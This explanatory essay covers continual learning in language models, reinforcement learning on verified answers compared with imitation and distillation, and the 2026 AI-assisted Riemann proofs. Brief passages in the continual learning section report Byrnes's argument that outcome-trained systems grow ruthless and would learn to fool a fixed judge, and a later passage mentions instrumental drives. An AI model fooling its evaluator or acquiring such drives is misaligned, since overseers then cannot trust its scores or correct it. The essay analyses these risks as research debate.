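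### A language model without linear algebra

Some replies to Byrnes rely on the fact that whatever a language model writes becomes part of what it reads next. He answers them with a thought experiment in which developers remove every trace of linear algebra (the mathematics of matrices) from a model's training text. They then put several linear algebra textbooks in the model's context and ask it hard questions that the books don't answer directly. Byrnes predicts that the model would fail.

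His reason is that the subject's concepts depend on one another. A sentence about eigenvectors means nothing to someone who hasn't learned matrix multiplication. A student gets through the book in weeks or months because her brain changes as she reads, so a page she couldn't follow in the first week makes sense in the fourth. The model's weights are the same each time it processes the page.

One reader replied that written reasoning removes the limit on successive steps. A single pass has a fixed depth, but the model can write down what it has worked out, and the next pass can start from there. Once it has worked out matrices, it could write an explanation that its early layers can process quickly, which would leave the later layers free for eigenvectors. The context would then serve much the same purpose as updated weights.

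Byrnes answers that the notes only add more textbook material. The textbooks already explain matrices well, and the model has to make sense of its own notes in one pass too. He compares the process to a relay of clever adults from a century before linear algebra, each of whom works for an hour and passes notes to the next. Nobody has time to absorb the concepts, so nobody can extend them, however many take part.

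The reader granted that current models would fail the test. But a future model might learn, through reward training, to write explanations suited to its own layers and to notice when one hasn't worked. This process could be messy and very inefficient, as it was when humans developed linear algebra.

They disagree about how far a new concept can be compressed into text that a fixed network grasps quickly. The relay doesn't settle this, because its result depends on the length of the shift. The adults fail with an hour each but might well succeed with a year each, and nobody knows what length of shift corresponds to a large model's layers. Byrnes said that no one had run the linear algebra experiment, and his other evidence is indirect. Companies spend billions of dollars a year on pretraining data, and models struggle with large private codebases unlike anything on the internet. Both facts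 fit his view, but they also fit the milder view that models learn less efficiently from context than from training.

Another reader suggested giving the model a database for recording new knowledge. In reply, Byrnes imagined Grog, a man from 30,000 BC who is given a thousand textbooks and asked for a cheaper laser scanner. Grog can look up the safety limit for a pulsed laser, but he doesn't know what a laser is. The reader objected that language models, unlike Grog, already understand most of what people have written. Byrnes agreed, but said that a model would be in Grog's position with a science that nobody has invented yet, as a person from today would be in 2100.

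Much research needs no such science. The reader who defended written reasoning pointed out that AI research can already draw on well-developed fields in which many discoveries remain to be made. *What are the real problems of continual learning?* also acknowledges that a mathematician may learn a new field more efficiently than a language model, but that the model may still find new results in it.

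### Deciding which new ideas to keep

If knowledge has to be in the weights, developers could put it there by repeatedly training a model on what it works out in its context. Byrnes counts this as real continual learning, although the learning comes from the program that assembles the data and updates the weights. He doubts that a closed group of language models could acquire useful new concepts this way.

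A field that doesn't exist yet has no texts to imitate, so the model must train on ideas it generates itself, many of which will be wrong. If it trains on ten ideas and nine are mistaken, the next version will build on the mistakes. Something has to separate the good ideas from the bad ones, and the model's own evaluation is a weak test because it comes from the same weights as the ideas.

Byrnes therefore thinks that the process needs some ground truth, or it will go wrong. Once developers use a ground truth to decide what to reinforce, it amounts to an objective. As the learning continues, the share of the system's training that comes from that objective approaches 100%, which dilutes the decent habits it picked up from human writing. That is why he expects continual learning to make the system ruthless.

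A reader objected that people learn constantly from surprises, which involve neither a reward nor an example to copy. Byrnes replied that surprises correct beliefs but don't settle what to do next, including which line of thought to pursue. In an unexplored field, predicting accurately isn't enough to decide which option to pursue.

The same reader proposed repeating the model's character training throughout, so that it never became a negligible share of the total. Byrnes answered that this training depends on patterns in human text, where people who write that they will be honest usually are honest afterwards. If they had always lied, the same training would produce a liar. The further the weights drift from what the model learned from human text, the less reason there is to expect the method to work. A separate judge with fixed weights wouldn't drift, but Byrnes expects that a system strongly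 optimized to satisfy it would find ways to fool it, and that the effect of weak optimization would fade over time.

This argument is more convincing about the need for a ground truth than about the ruthlessness that is supposed to follow. Whether training on a ground truth makes a system ruthless depends on what the ground truth is. A system trained with a proof checker, which tests whether a proof is valid, has much less to gain from money or influence than one trained on profit.

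*What are the real problems of continual learning?* gives a more hopeful view of the engineering. It reports that large pretrained models forget much less than small ones, which eases a long-standing fear that networks would lose old skills as they learned new ones. Developers can also move knowledge from context into weights, for example by training a model to make the same predictions without a document as it would with it. According to the essay, current models are weakest at cumulative learning, in which each thing learned makes the next easier to learn. The essay leaves open whether combining existing methods would be enough, and notes that cost often prevents people from trying.

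### Models that imitate learning histories

In 2022, Laskin and colleagues tried to do what Byrnes considers impossible, using a new method called algorithm distillation. They trained a transformer on records of reinforcement learning programs improving at simple tasks, then froze its weights and gave it new tasks of the same kind. Its scores rose from one attempt to the next, as if it had learned how to learn.

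Byrnes thinks the result is misleading because the tasks were simple and very similar, so a model could do well by identifying which familiar task it had been given. He compares this to watching a friend take an hour and twenty tries to beat an opponent in a video game, and then beating the same opponent yourself on your second try. You have learned that opponent's weak point, which is different from learning how to find weak points.

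He proposed a test to tell the two apart. Researchers would cut off the training records well before the teacher stopped improving, then see whether the imitator went on to outscore anything in the records. A reader thought a graph in a later paper, *Towards General-Purpose In-Context Learning Agents*, showed an imitator doing this, but later conceded that the imitator had probably seen much more of the teacher's progress than the graph showed.

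The same reader gave a better example, OmniRL, a model trained on many randomly generated tasks. It adapted to standard tasks it had never met, with a learning curve like that of a real learning algorithm, but it didn't surpass good programs trained on each task separately. Another reader built a small network that imitated a rule for choosing among slot machines. The training histories lasted 50 steps, and the network went on learning sensibly until step 100. This is a tiny but real example of an imitator that keeps learning beyond the length of its examples. However, the rule it copied needs only a count and an average payoff for each machine, which a network can keep in its activations far more easily than a million changing weights.

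Doc-to-LoRA, which the company Sakana AI presented in February 2026, avoids the problem of frozen weights. A LoRA adapter is a small set of extra weights added to a model to change its behaviour. Developers normally produce one by further training. Sakana instead trained a second network to read a document and generate the adapter, which moves the knowledge from the context into weights almost immediately. Byrnes said this was a cool idea but didn't count it as real continual learning. The method stores what a document contains, and somebody still has to write the document. A reader wondered whether much larger adapters, repeatedly updated from a system's own experience, could support the growth of new fields. That would again require a way to decide which experiences to keep.

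### The mathematics of 2026

When Byrnes wrote his essay, he could cite apparent agreement among mathematicians that language models had achieved a lot but had not produced useful new conceptual frameworks. Within the year, AI settled a question that many people had expected to require a new framework.

If the Riemann hypothesis is true, the number of primes below x differs from a standard estimate by not much more than the square root of x. The weaker quasi-Riemann hypothesis, in its usual form, limits the difference to roughly x raised to some fixed power below 1, which can be greater than one half.

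OpenAI announced a proof of the weaker statement on October 6, 2026, and number theorists have since worked through it. Quanta Magazine's *AI Proved the Quasi-Riemann Hypothesis. What Happens Now?* (2026) reports that the proof reveals hidden connections between old concepts and introduces no new ones, though mathematicians had long expected that such a proof would. Alexander Dunn of the Georgia Institute of Technology, whose techniques the proof used, called it "a surprising synthesis of well-known ideas". Maksym Radziwiłł of New York University, who also developed some of those techniques, told Quanta that most consequences of the full hypothesis already follow from the weaker one.

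Six weeks later, on November 20, the mathematician Levent Alpöge announced a proof of the full hypothesis that he had found with Anthropic's model Claude. He released it as about 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step. *The fallout from the proof of the Riemann hypothesis* (Yates, 2026) reports that the organisations responsible for Lean confirmed the proof by the next day. *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (Rubinstein, 2026) describes separate checks of all 175,187 files, including one by an independently written program, which found no errors. *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky as saying that a week earlier forecasters still put the date of a proof at 2035.

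### New concepts or new combinations

The quasi-Riemann proof fits well with Byrnes's account of language models. He argues that they are good at combining concepts already in their weights, and that the pretraining data contains so many concepts that they can do a lot without new ones. But the proof makes the limit he describes less important, because experts had misjudged which problems it would prevent models from solving.

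The Riemann proof is harder to classify. In an announcement that Mowshowitz reproduces in part, Alpöge described the argument as a descendant of one by Stepanov, who had treated an analogous problem in a different number system. Alpöge had been trying to combine two ideas from a simplified setting, one of them already "new and shocking", and guided the work to the right version of the real problem. After that, he wrote, Claude far outpaced him. He singled out a step that used theta lifts, an established construction in number theory. For a sum over numbers up to X, Claude suggested chaining together √X theta lifts, so a sum up to a million would need a thousand. Alpöge expected this use of them to astonish other mathematicians.

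Zador reports in *An Atlas of the Riemann Proof* that mathematicians have so far found no new kind of mathematics in the proof. In March, the mathematician Terence Tao had said that a problem like this would probably need either a new kind of mathematics or a connection between previously unconnected areas. The second possibility looks closer to what happened.

Zador sorted the steps of five computer-checked proofs into 35 fields of mathematics to measure how broad the Riemann proof was. It used the equivalent of 12 fields, more than any of the others, and 29% of the links between its steps joined two different fields. This is good evidence that the proof is broad, but weak evidence about whether it is novel. The sorting was automatic, and Zador, who is not a mathematician, defined the fields by grouping existing papers, so a step that introduced a wholly new concept would still have been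 placed in one of the old fields.

A firmer answer will have to wait until people understand the argument. The second draft of Rubinstein's guide for human readers was 265 pages long and still relied on thirteen statements it did not prove. The distinction may not be sharp in any case. A mathematician in 1800 could have understood a matrix, which is a table of numbers with rules for adding and multiplying. It became a new concept because people went on to think with it. We can't tell within weeks of the proof whether people will come to think with chains of theta lifts in the same way.

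Neither result passes the sealed data centre test. Alpöge supplied a direction and some of the ideas, and his timeline begins with a result OpenAI had published. The proof checker provided the kind of ground truth that Byrnes thinks continual learning needs. Yudkowsky similarly concluded that the methods should generalize to anything "you can definitely test".

The proofs do count against the idea that a language model can't work with a large body of interdependent material that wasn't in its training data. The Riemann proof consists of a vast number of interdependent intermediate results, and Claude helped build it within weeks. But most of those results were new statements about familiar objects, so they were easier to work with than linear algebra would be for a model whose training data never mentioned matrices.

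We can learn less about imitation from this evidence, because OpenAI and Anthropic also train their models with rewards. The models' successes are a fair test of Byrnes's argument about frozen weights, which covers such models too, but they can't show whether imitation alone would have been enough. Testing that would require giving a base model the same problems, the same proof checker and as much time to search.

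## What reinforcement learning on checked answers adds to a pretrained model

Researchers have run a small version of that test, mostly on competition mathematics. They give a base model hundreds of attempts at each problem and compare it with a copy that was also trained on outcomes. If the base model eventually solves everything the trained copy does, imitation had already supplied the ability, and a method other than outcome-based training might bring it out. If the trained copy solves problems that the base model can't solve in any practical number of attempts, that would support the premise that superhuman performance must come from optimizing outcomes.

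### How the training works

The rewards in these experiments are verifiable, meaning that a program can check each answer. *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes the usual set-up, in which the model gets a reward of 1 if its final answer is exactly right and 0 otherwise. For a programming problem, the code has to pass a set of tests. Training adjusts the model to raise its average reward over all the problems.

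The common version that subtracts a group's average reward from each reward is called GRPO (group relative policy optimization). It also divides the result by the spread of rewards in the group, which gives each rollout, or complete attempt, its "advantage". Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, write it as

Âᵢ = (rᵢ − r̄) / (σ + ε)

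Here rᵢ is the reward for rollout i, r̄ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of the group's rewards, and ε is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. Training makes the whole rollout more likely if its advantage is positive and less likely if it is negative. Many versions cap how far a single update can move any probability.

A correct rollout gets more weight when fewer rollouts in its group are correct. If one rollout in a group of eight is correct, the average reward is 0.125 and the standard deviation is 0.33, so the correct rollout gets an advantage of about 2.65 and each wrong one gets about −0.38. If four of the eight are correct, each correct rollout gets an advantage of 1 and each wrong one gets −1.

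If all eight fail, every reward equals the average and every advantage is zero, so the model learns nothing from the problem. Cai and colleagues call this a zero-advantage group. This happens most often on the hardest problems, from which the model has most to learn. If the model solves a problem once in 1,000 attempts, the chance that all eight rollouts fail is 0.999⁸, or about 99%. Training would have to return to that problem about 125 times, on average, to get one success.

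Programs that learn Go by playing against themselves don't have this difficulty. One side wins every game, so even a program that plays badly gets a training signal. This is one reason AlphaZero's success doesn't settle what the same kind of training can do for a language model facing a hard math problem.

### Counting attempts

The usual measure in this research is pass@k, the share of problems for which at least one of k attempts is correct. If a model solves a problem with probability p on each independent attempt, the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds is

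1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

If a model solves a problem once in 100 attempts on average, its pass@1 on that problem is 1%, but its pass@256 is about 92%. If it solves the problem once in 1,000 attempts, its pass@256 is about 23%. Pass@1 measures how well the model does in one try, while pass@k with a large k shows whether it can find a correct solution in a practical number of tries.

Training can improve one figure and worsen the other. For example, on a test with two problems, training might change a model's chance of solving each as follows.

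| | Problem A | Problem B | pass@1 | pass@256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 10% | 1% | 5.5% | 96% |
| After training | 90% | 0% | 45% | 50% |

The trained model is eight times as good on a single attempt, but no number of attempts will now get it through problem B.

### Base models catch up when they get more tries

Yue and colleagues found this pattern in real models in April 2025. For mathematics, they used Qwen2.5 base models with 7, 14 and 32 billion parameters, a mathematical version of the 7-billion-parameter model, and Meta's 8-billion-parameter LLaMA-3.1. They compared each with a version that had gone straight from pretraining to reinforcement learning. The six benchmarks ranged from GSM8K, a set of school word problems, to the 2024 American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), a hard competition for strong high-school students.

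The trained models solved more problems than their base models when k was 1. As k rose into the tens or hundreds, the base models overtook them on every benchmark. On the Minerva benchmark, the 32-billion-parameter base model solved about 9% more of the problems than its trained counterpart at k = 128. One trained model began nearly 30% ahead of its base model but still fell behind as k rose. In a model tracked during training, pass@1 rose while pass@256 fell.

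They found the same crossover in programming and in problems that include images, in both cases starting from models already trained to follow instructions. The choice of algorithm made little difference. Six popular methods all left a large gap between the trained model's pass@1 and the base model's pass@256, so none came close to making the base model's occasional successes reliable.

The researchers concluded that the training had made good reasoning easier to sample but had not created new kinds of reasoning. As further evidence, they reported that base models gave high probability to the text the trained models wrote. This evidence is weaker than the pass@k results because the measure averages log probability over the tokens in an answer. A wordier version of the same argument can therefore score as more probable, even if the base model would hardly ever have produced the argument.

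*When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary* (2026) sorts problems by how often the base model solves them and finds that the ones lost in training are those it solves only occasionally. Training commits the model to one way of answering and removes the alternatives that sometimes worked. The proposed remedy preserves those alternatives but, according to the paper, doesn't find solutions the base model lacked. If a better method can prevent the loss, the narrowing Yue and colleagues observed is a defect of particular training recipes, but that wouldn't show that reinforcement learning had added anything new.

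### Lucky guesses

A large k makes it easier to be right by accident. Every AIME answer is a whole number from 0 to 999, so random guessing would hit the right one about 12% of the time in 128 tries and about 64% in 1,024 tries. A base model that spreads its guesses widely could therefore beat a trained model that keeps giving the same wrong answer.

Yue and colleagues checked for this by reading the reasoning behind correct answers to problems that a model solved less than 5% of the time. On GSM8K, the base model and the trained model each solved 25 such problems. The base model produced at least one sound argument for 24 of its 25, and the trained model for 23. On the AIME, the base model produced a sound argument for five of the six problems that the researchers could judge clearly, and the trained model for four of six.

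So most of the successes that were checked were real. But the AIME sample is far too small to show which model can solve a wider range of problems, and few people would consider GSM8K hard enough to test the limit of a model's reasoning. Lucky guesses are less of a concern in the programming results, because code is very unlikely to pass a full set of tests by chance.

### Longer training

The models that Yue and colleagues tested had at most 32 billion parameters, and their training was short by the standards of large laboratories. One of the programming models trained on 12,000 problems for 832 steps. If reinforcement learning slowly expands the range of problems a model can solve, an experiment of this size could miss the effect. Yue and colleagues called for larger training runs and for tasks in which a model interacts with an environment over many turns.

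A group at Nvidia tested the effect of longer training in *ProRL* (Liu, Diao and colleagues, 2025). They trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model for more than 2,000 steps on a mixture of mathematics, programming, science, logic puzzles and instruction-following. A penalty kept the model from drifting too far from a reference copy, which the researchers periodically replaced with a more recent version of the model so that training could continue.

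The trained model beat the starting model across a wide range of k (the number of attempts per problem), and it solved some logic puzzles that the starting model had failed in every attempt. The gains were largest where the starting model had been weak. On some mathematics tests where the starting model was already strong, the range of problems it could solve stayed the same or shrank after training, much as Yue and colleagues would have predicted.

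This is direct evidence against the idea that reinforcement learning can never extend what a model can solve, but what the model learned is less clear. The starting model wasn't a pure base model, because it had already imitated the written reasoning of DeepSeek-R1, a much larger model. It may also have had most of the skills that an unfamiliar puzzle required but failed to combine them.

### Making each step more reliable

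A model that gets each step of a calculation right 30% of the time will complete five steps in a row about 0.24% of the time. If training raises the rate for each step to 70%, it will complete all five about 17% of the time. In *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) argue that reinforcement learning creates abilities this way, by improving skills the model already has. The model can then solve problems that were practically out of reach because they need several of those skills in a row.

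The researchers tested the idea on four invented systems of algebra, with names such as the Enigma System and the Knitting System. The rules would have been unlike anything in the models' pretraining data. They used GRPO to train Llama, Qwen and Gemma models on single operations only, with 3,200 examples for each system, and then asked them to carry out two to five operations in a row.

Training on single steps enabled the models to solve longer problems they had previously failed. A model's success on a long problem correlated with the product of its success rates on the separate steps (correlations of 0.69 to 0.96). Some skills got worse during training, because raising the average reward can make a model worse at an uncommon kind of problem.

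Whether this counts as a new ability depends on how many attempts the base model gets. Wang and colleagues treat a problem as beyond a model if its success rate is below about 2.3%, a threshold they derive from seeing no successes in 128 attempts. A model with a success rate of 0.24% falls below that threshold, but it would still have about a 27% chance of solving the problem at least once in 128 attempts, and about a 92% chance in 1,024. Yue and colleagues would say that the base model could already solve it. The two groups disagree more about what counts as a new ability than about what happens during training.

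For long problems the disagreement disappears. If a model gets each step right 30% of the time, it completes a chain of thirty steps about twice in 10¹⁶ attempts, which is too rare for any practical amount of sampling to find. At 99% per step, it succeeds 74% of the time. Training that only makes a model more reliable at each step can therefore let it solve problems that its base model could not solve in practice.

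### A few solutions from a teacher

Cai and colleagues accept that ordinary training gets stuck on problems where every rollout fails, and they try to supply the missing success. Their method has three stages:

1. They give the model 256 attempts at each training problem and record when it first succeeds.
2. They pick ten problems that it solved only after more than 32 attempts, and ten that it didn't solve at all but that seemed closest to its reach. A stronger teacher model writes out solutions to these twenty, and the model learns to imitate them.
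3. They run GRPO on a range of problems chosen to be hard without being hopeless.

The process runs for three rounds, each starting with a measurement of the current model. It needs only about sixty teacher-written solutions, while ordinary training to imitate a teacher often uses many thousands.

The researchers tried this on five versions of Qwen, Llama and DeepSeek models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, using two years of the AIME and a set of 500 other competition problems as tests. Average pass@256 rose by 9.8 percentage points over the starting models, while ordinary reinforcement learning lowered it by 0.5 points. The gain shows that this form of reinforcement learning can considerably increase the share of problems a model can solve within 256 attempts.

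This gain came from imitating the teacher's sixty solutions as well as from training on outcomes. Those solutions can't contain the answers to hundreds of test problems, so the model must have learned something more general. The teacher was told to try several approaches, criticize its own work explicitly and check for coherence, and the model may have learned these habits. If so, imitation made the model able to use them, and rewards then made it use them consistently.

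Yue and colleagues found that large-scale direct imitation of a teacher also extends the range of problems a model can solve. In both cases the teacher already has the ability that the model learns. A developer trying to build the most capable model in the world has no stronger model to copy, so the first successes must come from somewhere else. The model could make vastly more attempts, or it could start on easier problems and work upwards, as long as each level of difficulty makes the next one solvable often enough to learn from.

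### Better sampling from an untrained model

If reinforcement learning mainly makes good answers easier to sample, a better sampling method might have the same effect without further training. Karan and Du tested this in *Reasoning with Sampling* (2025), using only the base model's probabilities.

Their method sharpens the choice between complete answers, whereas lowering the temperature sharpens the choice of each fragment separately. Suppose a model starts an answer with "A" 60% of the time and "B" 40% of the time. After "A", six continuations are equally likely, so each complete answer has a probability of 10%. After "B", there is only one continuation, so that answer has a probability of 40%. A temperature of 0.5 squares the probabilities at each step and rescales them to total 100%, so the model starts with "A" 69% of the time. Doing the same to the probabilities of complete answers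 gives the "B" answer 73%. In a mathematical argument, this favours an opening with a likely continuation over a more probable opening whose continuations are each unlikely.

Nobody can list every complete answer, so Karan and Du approximate the result. They repeatedly rewrite part of an answer and use the base model's probabilities to decide whether to keep the change, without rewards or an answer checker. On single attempts at mathematics, programming and science questions, this method came close to models trained with GRPO and sometimes beat them. It did better than those models when several attempts were allowed, because it kept the variety of answers that reinforcement learning tends to remove.

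The GRPO models in the comparison had trained on mathematics, so they had less of an advantage in the other subjects. The sampling method also has to generate several times as much text for each answer. Even so, the result is the best evidence that much of what reinforcement learning delivers in models of this size was already present after imitation. In this case, a developer can get most of the benefit without training on outcomes, by using more compute for each answer.

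### What the laboratories disclose

Frontier models have had far more reinforcement learning than any of these. When OpenAI released its reasoning model o3 in April 2025, it said it had used about ten times as much computing power for reinforcement learning as it had for the previous model, o1, and was still seeing gains. In July 2025 xAI said it had run reinforcement learning for Grok 4 on the scale of pretraining. That would make reinforcement learning, once a small addition, a major part of the total computing power used in training.

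The same month, OpenAI announced that an experimental model had solved five of the six problems at that year's International Mathematical Olympiad, enough for a gold medal. Alexander Wei, who worked on the model, credited advances in general-purpose reinforcement learning and in using more computing power while answering. Wei also said that olympiad proofs run to several pages and are hard to check, so progress on them required going beyond simple verifiable rewards. Wei's account gives the developers' view of what mattered but doesn't compare the model with its base model.

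Later announcements have been broader. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* credits work on pretraining, reinforcement learning and alignment together. In *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, Anthropic lists the allocation of computing power as one of three things it wants the public to be able to track.

The most useful figures came out in November and December 2026, as part of a debate about how to slow AI development. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, OpenAI's chief scientist Pachocki (2026) reported how well the company's base models predict text they haven't seen, and proposed using this measure, called pretraining loss, as a common yardstick for safety limits. A lower loss means better prediction. Anthropic's reply, *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026), notes that the measure doesn't depend on the reinforcement learning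 stage. It can therefore help separate what pretraining and reinforcement learning each contribute.

Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, compared OpenAI's losses with scores on Anthropic's internal version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one number. *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* (Faisal, 2026) reports the figures.

| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
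|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.90 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.90 | 142.5 |
| o3 | about 0.90 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | about 0.88 | 137 |

GPT-4o, o1 and o3 were almost equally good at prediction, with losses between 0.902 and 0.904, but o3 scored 22 points higher than GPT-4o. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) attributes much of that gain to reinforcement learning. Anthropic's Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet show the same pattern with a smaller gain. They had nearly identical losses but scored 130, 133 and 140.

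GPT-4.5, by contrast, was better at prediction than any of the other three. A loss of 0.903 means that the model gave the correct next fragment a probability of about 40.5% on average (a geometric average), and GPT-4.5 raised this to about 41.6%. It scored 10 points more than GPT-4o but 12 fewer than o3. Small improvements in prediction can evidently raise scores a lot, but over this period reinforcement learning raised them more.

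The comparison doesn't fully isolate reinforcement learning. GPT-4o had already been trained further after pretraining, so 127 isn't a base model's score. Some of the reasoning models' advantage also comes from the extra computation they use by writing at length before they answer. Most importantly, nobody has published how GPT-4o's base model performs with hundreds of attempts at each problem. The 22 points are a gain in ordinary performance, like the gains Yue and colleagues found at k = 1, and are compatible with either account of where the ability came from.

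### Two readings of the same record

Pachocki writes that the other methods are mostly "harnessing" an intelligence that comes from learning to predict. Kaplan puts more emphasis on reinforcement learning, arguing that it can add so much capability that a model's loss sets a rough minimum on what the model can do but no maximum. A limit on loss alone would have blocked GPT-4.5 but allowed the more capable o3.

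*Pre-training is (still) not plateauing* (Raschka, 2026) states the common view among engineers that pretraining gives a model its knowledge and later training lets the model use it. This is closer to Pachocki's view. Both descriptions fit the numbers, because if earlier models used little of the knowledge they had from pretraining, later training can produce most of a given year's improvement just by making that knowledge accessible.

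The timing of progress supports a large role for reinforcement learning. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* reports that the best score on its index grew almost twice as fast after April 2024 as in the two years before. The speedup roughly coincided with the arrival of reasoning models. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) found strong evidence of acceleration in three of four measures and also linked it to reasoning models.

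In *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a forum thread begun in 2024, a pseudonymous researcher made a sharper version of the argument. The acceleration in 2024 came from OpenAI, whose rate of progress roughly doubled, while Anthropic's rate doubled only in late 2025. If each company sped up once, at a different time, a likely cause is something they adopted at those different times, and large-scale reinforcement learning for reasoning is an obvious candidate. Others attribute Anthropic's later change to the use of AI in its own research, and the dates alone aren't enough to tell which explanation is right.

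Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, reads OpenAI's figures as showing that its progress from 2023 to late 2025 came almost entirely from training after pretraining and the shift to reasoning models. Loss differed little between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which were released almost three years apart. Mowshowitz adds that OpenAI changed how it divides text into tokens during this period, which could distort the comparison, and that it tested its models on a small amount of text.

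Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, calculate that pretraining loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026 and by about 0.156 a year afterwards, seven times as fast. The models that produced the mathematical proofs of autumn 2026 belong to this later period. At OpenAI, at least, the achievements of 2026 came from much better imitation as well as from reinforcement learning.

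### From small models to large ones

The small experiments are most useful for understanding mechanisms. When every rollout in a group fails, a model of any size gets no signal from that group, so a frontier model also needs an occasional success before it can learn from outcomes. The loss of variety could also occur at any scale, although large laboratories have strong reasons to prevent it, because a model needs to keep exploring to improve.

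They provide much less evidence about how far the process can go. A frontier model starts with a better base, so there are more problems it can sometimes solve. It may train on millions of problems, and each one it masters can raise its chances on slightly harder ones. Suppose the model initially solves a problem once in a billion attempts. Training directly on that problem is hopeless, but training on easier, related problems might raise the rate to one in a hundred, which is high enough for ordinary GRPO to work. Comparing the final model with the original base would then show a large new ability, even though each update only strengthened something the model already did occasionally.

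ProRL and the algebra experiment both show short stretches of such a climb. A frontier laboratory could find out how long the climb can become by giving its base model a very large number of attempts at the problems its finished model solves. Success within a few thousand attempts would support Yue and colleagues' claim even for frontier models, while failure after many millions would show that training on outcomes had produced an ability that imitation had not.

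### Whether reliability is a superhuman ability

Even if reinforcement learning only made rare successes reliable, the resulting model could be superhuman in the modest sense of beating the best person at a task. A mathematician who could solve any olympiad problem once in a thousand attempts, without knowing which attempt was right, would not win a medal. If 90% of their attempts were right, they would be the best competitor in the world.

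Reliability matters more when users can't check a model's answers. With a proof checker, a user can let a base model make a thousand attempts and keep the one that works. At ten cents an attempt, a success rate of one in a thousand costs about $100 per solution, and a rate of one in a million costs about $100,000. Training mainly saves money in such cases, though without the savings people may not try at all. Without a checker, the user can't tell which of the thousand conflicting answers is right, and so needs a model that is usually right the first time.

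Many tasks also allow only one attempt. An agent that negotiates a contract or repairs a running server can't try 256 versions and keep the best. Such tasks often have many steps, so small gains in reliability at each step compound. A model could therefore surpass people at them without any ideas new to its base model.

A model can also become more reliable without training on outcomes. Low temperature and better sampling both help, using only what the model learned by imitation. They work best when the right answer is already among the model's most probable answers. When it is one of thousands of unlikely possibilities, something has to pick it out. A proof checker can do this while the model is in use, but that is also selecting for outcomes, even if the model's weights never change.

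## Distillation, and when copying selected work counts as training on outcomes

Distillation trains one model, the student, to imitate the outputs of another, the teacher. The student never receives a reward for a correct answer, yet it can perform better than if it had been trained directly with reinforcement learning. A model could become superhuman by copying a superhuman teacher, which seems to contradict the premise that superhuman performance requires optimizing outcomes.

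### Copying solutions and taking corrections

In ordinary distillation, the teacher writes out solutions and the student learns to predict them, as it would any other text. These examples cover only situations the teacher gets into. If the student makes an early mistake that the teacher never makes, the examples don't show it how to recover, and one mistake leads to more. Thinking Machines Lab's *On-Policy Distillation*, published in October 2025, compares this to learning chess by watching a grandmaster, whose games seldom reach the positions a beginner has to play.

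In on-policy distillation, the student writes the solution and the teacher grades every token, or fragment of text, in it. In the lab's version, a token's score is

log (teacher's probability for the token) − log (student's probability for the token)

If the student gave a token a 50% probability and the teacher gave it 5%, the score is −2.3, and training makes the token less likely. The lab's example is a trick question about ice cubes in a frying pan. The student did the arithmetic but did not account for the ice melting. The teacher gave low scores to the tokens that began the mistaken lines of reasoning. It did not penalize the wrong final answer, because it would have predicted the same answer after that reasoning.

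The lab also gives a token no credit for making later tokens score better. According to the relocation claim, that kind of credit produces instrumental drives. So on-policy distillation lacks the supposed cause of those drives, even though it runs on reinforcement learning software.

### What copying saves

*DeepSeek-R1* (2025) compared distillation with direct reinforcement learning on the same base model, Qwen2.5-32B. One copy went through more than 10,000 steps of reinforcement learning on mathematics, programming and science. Another was trained only to imitate 800,000 curated samples from the DeepSeek-R1 model, which is much larger and had learned to reason through reinforcement learning. The distilled copy solved 72.6% of the problems on the 2024 AIME, compared with 47.0% for the copy trained by reinforcement learning. On the programming benchmark LiveCodeBench, the scores were 57.2%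 and 40.2%.

Distillation can work with far fewer examples. *Why Distillation can Outperform Zero-RL* (2025) trained a base model on 920 of DeepSeek-R1's solutions, one for each AIME problem from 1983 to 2023, and the resulting model beat the same base model trained directly with reinforcement learning.

On-policy distillation takes even less computing power. Thinking Machines Lab quotes figures from Alibaba's Qwen team for a model that scored 55.0% on the AIME after ordinary distillation. Reinforcement learning raised that score to 67.6% in 17,920 processor hours, while on-policy distillation raised it to 74.4% in 1,800. In its own replication, the lab raised a similar model's score from 60% to 70% with an estimated 9 to 30 times less computing power than further ordinary distillation would have needed.

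Part of the saving comes from the amount of feedback. A 0-or-1 reward gives one score for a solution that may run to 10,000 tokens, whereas a teacher scores every token. The rest comes from skipping the search, since the student only has to learn the strategy the search ended with. The lab trained a base model with reinforcement learning for 70 steps, then used the result to teach a fresh copy of the same base model, which caught up in fewer than ten steps. The lab concludes that reinforcement learning uses most of its computing power to look for strategies that work.

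### Students that pass their teachers

A student can also go a little further than its teacher. Yang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Learning beyond Teacher*, took a 4-billion-parameter model, trained a copy on mathematics with 0-or-1 rewards, and used that copy to teach the original. Their method compares the teacher's probabilities with the original model's and exaggerates the difference:

log p(student) = log p(teacher) + (λ − 1) × [log p(teacher) − log p(original)]

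The student's probabilities then need rescaling to add up to one. Setting λ to 1 gives ordinary on-policy distillation. Suppose there are two possible next steps, and reinforcement learning raised the probability of the better one from 10% to 40%. With λ at 1.25, the student's target for that step is about 51%.

On four sets of competition problems, the original model averaged 15.4%, the teacher 46.0% and the student 48.0%. Another 100 steps of reinforcement learning raised the teacher's average only to 46.9%, so extra training alone does not explain the student's lead. In another experiment, one student learned from a mathematics teacher and a programming teacher and outperformed both teachers.

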